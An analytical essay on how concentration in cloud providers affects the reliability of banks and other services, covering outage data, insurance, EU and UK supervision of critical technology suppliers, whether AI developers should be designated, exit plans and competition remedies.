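Sharing a cloud provider makes the average firm more reliable but makes joint failures worse, as happens when many websites move to one DNS provider. Which effect matters more depends on how harm grows with the number of firms that are down. If ten failed firms do ten times the harm of one, the shared provider does a third as much harm as separate systems. Harm grows faster than that when people run out of alternatives. The shared provider loses its advantage once each doubling of the number of failed firms multiplies the harm by about 2.4. If each doubling multiplies it by four, the shared provider does about 26 times as much harm as separate systems.

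A shared provider makes some payments more reliable and others less. A transfer between two banks fails if either bank is down, which happens 0.6 per cent of the time with separate systems but only 0.1 per cent with a shared provider, because the two banks are then down at the same moments. But a shopper who carries cards from two banks needs only one of them to work. Both cards fail together for about five minutes a year with separate systems and for nearly nine hours with a shared provider.

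Hospitals are more like the shopper, because one that loses its computers can send some patients to a neighbour, unless the neighbour has lost the same service. *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* (Kehoe, 2026) reports that during the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026, some British hospitals rescheduled procedures, Japan's Digital Agency could not receive email and New Zealand's immigration service paused visa processing. Kehoe works for Ookla, which owns the complaint-tracking site Downdetector.

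The example exaggerates the contrast. Firms that run their own systems often buy the same software, so their failures are not fully independent, as the CrowdStrike crash showed. A large cloud provider usually loses one region or service, and very rarely everything.

### Why no firm pays for the joint loss

In the example, a bank that moves to the shared provider gains about 17 hours of service a year. The move also leaves other banks' customers with one fewer place to turn during an outage, but the bank bears almost none of their loss. A bank that stayed out would win some business during the nine hours when everyone else was down, but hardly enough to pay for a data centre. Failing alone may also be more embarrassing than failing with everyone else, which gives managers another reason to join.

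Insurance could put a price on the shared risk, but insurers have covered little of it. *The State as Tenant* (Commuri, 2026), a student essay for a Cambridge risk prize, compiled industry estimates for seven large outages between 2020 and 2025. By these estimates, insurers paid 5 to 15 per cent of the losses, including about $800 million of the $5.4 billion lost in the CrowdStrike crash.

Cloud outages are hard to insure for the same reason that they defeat redundancy, because many failures happen at once. An insurer pays this year's claims out of premiums from customers who had no loss, which works for house fires because few houses burn in the same week. One fault at a large cloud provider can lead a large share of an insurer's customers to claim on the same day. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, respond by excluding such events or capping what they will pay.

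Commuri also notes that American cyber-insurance premiums fell by 4 per cent in early 2025 and considers this mispricing, since the shared exposure was growing. That may be right, but insurers had also been paying out less than they expected, which could explain the fall.

### The case for scale, and what the figures can settle

Timothy Wood, a computer scientist at George Washington University, argued in the Washington Examiner's *How do cloud service outages happen?* that size makes large providers cheaper and lets them offer a better service. They can afford specialists in power, networks and security that a regional bank could not keep busy. Wood acknowledged that one glitch at such a provider can cause trouble around the world.

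Good evidence on whether the cloud is safer would compare the same kind of workload on a cloud and on its owner's machines, but most published figures cover only one of the two. Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages, counted about 80 hours of significant outages in 2020 and more than 150 in 2025, according to Commuri. Over the same years the combined market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google rose from 58 to 63 per cent, and Commuri argues that the two trends reinforce each other.

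The three companies' share grew by less than a tenth while outage hours nearly doubled, so most of the increase probably has a cause other than concentration, such as the number of services on offer. The count also leaves out the hours customers would have lost on their own servers. Parametrix has a commercial interest in companies worrying about outages, and the essay dates Amazon's October 2025 outage to the 25th, five days late, so the figures need some care.

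Its loss estimates give some support to the cloud. They put the cost of Amazon's 15-hour outage at $500 million to $650 million. CrowdStrike's crash, which struck computers that companies mostly ran themselves, cost eight to eleven times as much. Engineers at Amazon could repair one region for all their customers, whereas technicians had to visit many of the crashed Windows machines one by one.

Financial regulators have better data because firms must report to them. In 2026, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, including the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), published their first count of major technology incidents. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* gives 3,383 for 2025, or 0.18 per firm, which is one every five or six years. About a third crossed national borders, and the direct effect on customers was generally small.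 According to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*, the authorities did not regard the total as a sign of structural weakness.

Nearly a third of the incidents began with a failure at a third party. Whether suppliers are less reliable than the firms themselves also depends on what share of the firms' systems they run. If they run half, their systems are about half as likely to fail as the ones the firms run themselves, but if they run a fifth, their systems are about twice as likely to fail. PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality* adds that the third parties include technology companies inside a bank's own group, so the share of incidents that began at outside suppliers is smaller.

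The European Central Bank (ECB) found a lower figure for a different set of events. About one in five cyber incidents at euro-area banks started with third parties, and malicious acts made up a fairly small share of the major incidents (EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*).

British figures give a rough idea of how reliable banks are. Nine large banks and building societies reported at least 803 hours of unplanned outages in just over two years, according to returns that Parliament's Treasury Committee published in March 2025. That averages about 41 hours a year each, or 0.5 per cent of the time, somewhat worse than the 0.3 per cent in the example. But many of those hours affected only one service, and some of the faults arose at suppliers, so the figure doesn't measure how reliable a bank's own machines are.

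### A bank that failed alone

On Monday 16 November 2026, JPMorgan Chase customers could not log in or move money for much of the day. The bank blamed a software bug in an "on-premise" hardware system, meaning equipment on its own sites. No cloud provider was to blame, and JPMorgan Chase has more money to spend on technology than almost any other bank, so the outage is good evidence that leaving the cloud would not by itself make a bank reliable.

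The failure stayed mostly where it began, though. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026), in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, reported that Bank of America and Citigroup had no trouble with their own services. Their customers had delays only when the other side of a payment was at Chase. Zelle, an instant-transfer network owned by seven large American banks, was fully operational, although some transfers were slow because a bank at one end was slow. A JPMorgan Chase spokesman said it was "not a systemic issue", which fits these reports. If the bug had been in a service that all these banks rented, having a second account at another of them would not have helped customers.

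Amazon's outage in October 2025 interrupted both payment processing at Lloyds Banking Group and the British tax authority's online portal on the same day, according to Commuri. A year later, a power fault at Google's London data centre disrupted several British banks at once.

The six November outages on Kerravala's list include failures of both shared services and companies' own systems. Microsoft and Workday were selling a shared service to thousands of companies. JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Apple had faults in their own systems, and United's pilots could not get the final weight of their aircraft. Six cases in one week are far too few to show which kind of system fails more often.

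### Supervising the suppliers

Bank supervisors used to deal with outsourcing by holding each bank responsible for its suppliers. That misses the shared risk when 100 banks each have a sensible contract with the same company. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) justified new rules by saying that a failure at one of a few suppliers could affect many firms and threaten the stability of the financial system.

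The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It sets common rules for how financial firms manage technology risk, report incidents, test their systems and deal with suppliers. It also lets the three supervisory authorities designate some suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how they chose these suppliers. The authorities first collected the registers of technology contracts that every financial firm keeps. They then assessed suppliers on criteria that include how much damage a failure would do, how essential the functions are and whether firms could find a substitute.

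Britain's regime is based on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* gives details of the first designations, which took effect in 2026.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| First designations | 18 November 2025 | 13 July 2026 |
| Number of suppliers | 19 | 4 |
| Which ones | Cloud, data-centre, network and financial-technology companies, among them Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle |
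| Who decides | The three supervisory authorities | The Treasury, after consulting the regulators and the supplier |
| Main powers | Demand information, inspect, make recommendations, and impose penalties in some circumstances | Gather information, assess resilience, make and enforce rules |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Not designated | Not designated |

The EU published its list on the day of Cloudflare's largest outage in years, and Cloudflare was not on it. A register of contracts makes it easier to identify companies that banks pay directly than companies that handle traffic for the websites of the banks' other suppliers.

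British regulators can write rules for suppliers, while their EU counterparts mostly make recommendations. British oversight covers only the services that matter to the financial system, not the rest of Amazon's or Microsoft's business. In both the UK and the EU, banks remain responsible for managing their own supplier risks.

Jurisdiction is also a problem. The largest cloud providers have American parent companies, and the control plane for some of their worldwide functions is in the United States. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that the EU's list named some European subsidiaries but that regulators might still have limited control over the cloud providers. A British inspector can ask a subsidiary in Dublin or Luxembourg how it would cope if it lost the systems in Virginia, but may have no power to make engineers there change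 anything.

So far the supervisors have mostly gathered information and agreed to share it. The European and British authorities signed a cooperation memorandum in January 2026. In September the European Banking Authority issued guidelines on non-technology suppliers (Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026)). In November the ECB advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud companies and to plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*.

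Both the EU and Britain had designated Microsoft by the time its email service failed worldwide on 12 November. The failure does not prove that the rules are ineffective, because Britain's designation was only four months old and a supervisor cannot be expected to find a defect that Microsoft's own tests had missed. A fairer test of the rules will be whether regulators make Microsoft prove that the partitions and load tests it promised are in place.

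### Whether the rules cover AI

On 2 December 2026, the officials who run the EU regime said in Paris that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, who helps direct the oversight work, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but nobody gave a date (Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026)). In Britain, the Treasury Committee had recommended in January 2026 that the government designate AI and cloud providers. The committee welcomed the four cloud designations and said specific AI firms might have to follow, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

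There is a fair argument for waiting to designate AI suppliers. One of the EU's criteria is whether firms could find a substitute, and AI models have more substitutes than email or cloud databases. Designating a supplier that banks could easily replace would add cost and might make a few large developers look officially approved.

The argument weakens as AI moves into work that banks cannot pause. Firms may also depend on a model without having chosen it. For example, a bank may buy customer-service software from a company that buys its model from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the bank has no contract with the model's developer. Business Quarter notes that existing rules require firms to consider such indirect dependencies, but a register helps only if the software company discloses them. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, reported in October 2025 that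 the authorities' monitoring of AI was still at an early stage and had gaps in its data.

AI also creates a risk that DORA's outage rules were not written for, because several banks using similar models could make the same mistake while every server works normally. In November, the ECB warned about similar investment decisions as well as outages.

### What an exit plan can do

DORA requires firms to plan how they would leave a supplier of important services. An exit plan is useful if the supplier goes bankrupt, raises its prices sharply or falls under a government order, because the customer then has weeks or months to move. Most of the outages described so far ended within a day, long before a bank could have moved its payment system.

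Exit plans can also fail together. Suppose Amazon's customers, who accounted for 29 per cent of cloud spending in late 2025, all planned to move to Microsoft and Google, which had 33 per cent between them. If spending is a fair guide to load, those two would need about 88 per cent more capacity all at once. Each plan could look sound to the bank that wrote it. Only a supervisor who sees all the plans can work out their combined demand, which is one of the better arguments for these powers.

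Critics object that testing and planning leave the concentration exactly where it was. Commuri's essay has an index that makes the objection concrete. It multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1: the share of a state's essential functions that run on commercial clouds, the share of the largest provider, and the difficulty of leaving. For Britain the essay's rough estimates give

0.65 × 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.27

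If good exit plans halved the third number, the index would also halve, to 0.13. But the largest provider would still have 55 per cent, and its next outage would stop the same services at the same moment. In the index, being able to leave a company offsets depending on it, which is reasonable for a dispute that lasts years but wrong for a fault that lasts hours.

Fallbacks that are already running would help with both. They cost more, and as the 70-per-cent-full data lines showed, someone has to check that the spare capacity is still there. Supervisors could require such fallbacks for payment systems but not for less urgent services.

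### The competition remedy

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, wants to reduce the concentration itself. Six days after the Microsoft outage began, Mir (2026), in *Outage Chaos*, blamed reliance on a few "cloud monopolists" and called for effective antitrust law and interoperability requirements, meaning rules that one company's product must work with a rival's. If a database or login system behaved the same way on two clouds, a customer could run on both without writing its software twice. The EFF had already supported vigorous antitrust enforcement in comments on cloud computing to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Electronic Frontier Foundation (2023)).

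After Amazon's October 2025 outage, a letter to FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also complained that many firms, including financial institutions, relied on a single cloud provider (CyberScoop). *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a report hosted by Vanderbilt University, describes a $600 billion market that lacks the competition it needs to be healthy.

If more competition spread the 100 firms evenly over five independent providers, each down 0.1 per cent of the time, each firm would still be down for nine hours a year. But a provider's failure would stop only 20 firms, and all 100 would almost never be down together. If the smaller providers were only half as reliable, each firm would be down for about 18 hours a year. That is still less than the 26 hours on their own systems, and the firms would avoid the joint failure.

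Antitrust suits are an uncertain way to make the cloud more resilient. An article in ProMarket points out that antitrust law exists to punish abuse of market power, not to require resilience. In the Google Search case, a court found a monopoly but declined to break it up. The article suggests treating cloud companies more like telephone companies, which must keep backup power, offer customers backup options and report outages. The law-review article *Systemically Important Technology* bases its approach on the rules that regulators wrote for the largest banks after the 2008 financial crisis.

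I find the interoperability half of the EFF's proposal stronger than the antitrust half. Breaking up a provider would reduce the damage from a fault only if the new companies also separated their software and control planes, and a split by line of business might not do that. Interoperability would make switching easier, which would help a bank that wanted to keep a second copy of its systems running with another provider, regardless of the providers' market shares. Easier switching would not help with a bug like JPMorgan's, though, and a standard interface used by every cloud would be another shared component.

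Competition is also the slowest of these remedies, since an antitrust case might take most of a decade. Regulators could act sooner by asking the 19 suppliers next year for evidence that their partitions work.

The evidence from banking shows a weakness but does not establish drift. Cloud spending has become more concentrated in three companies, but those figures cover every industry, and the EU's incident count starts in 2025. The contract registers could provide the missing data. If the supervisory authorities used them to calculate the HHI for banks' essential services, with the same method each year, they would have a regular measurement of how many independent suppliers are left. Almost none of the other systems in these cases has one.
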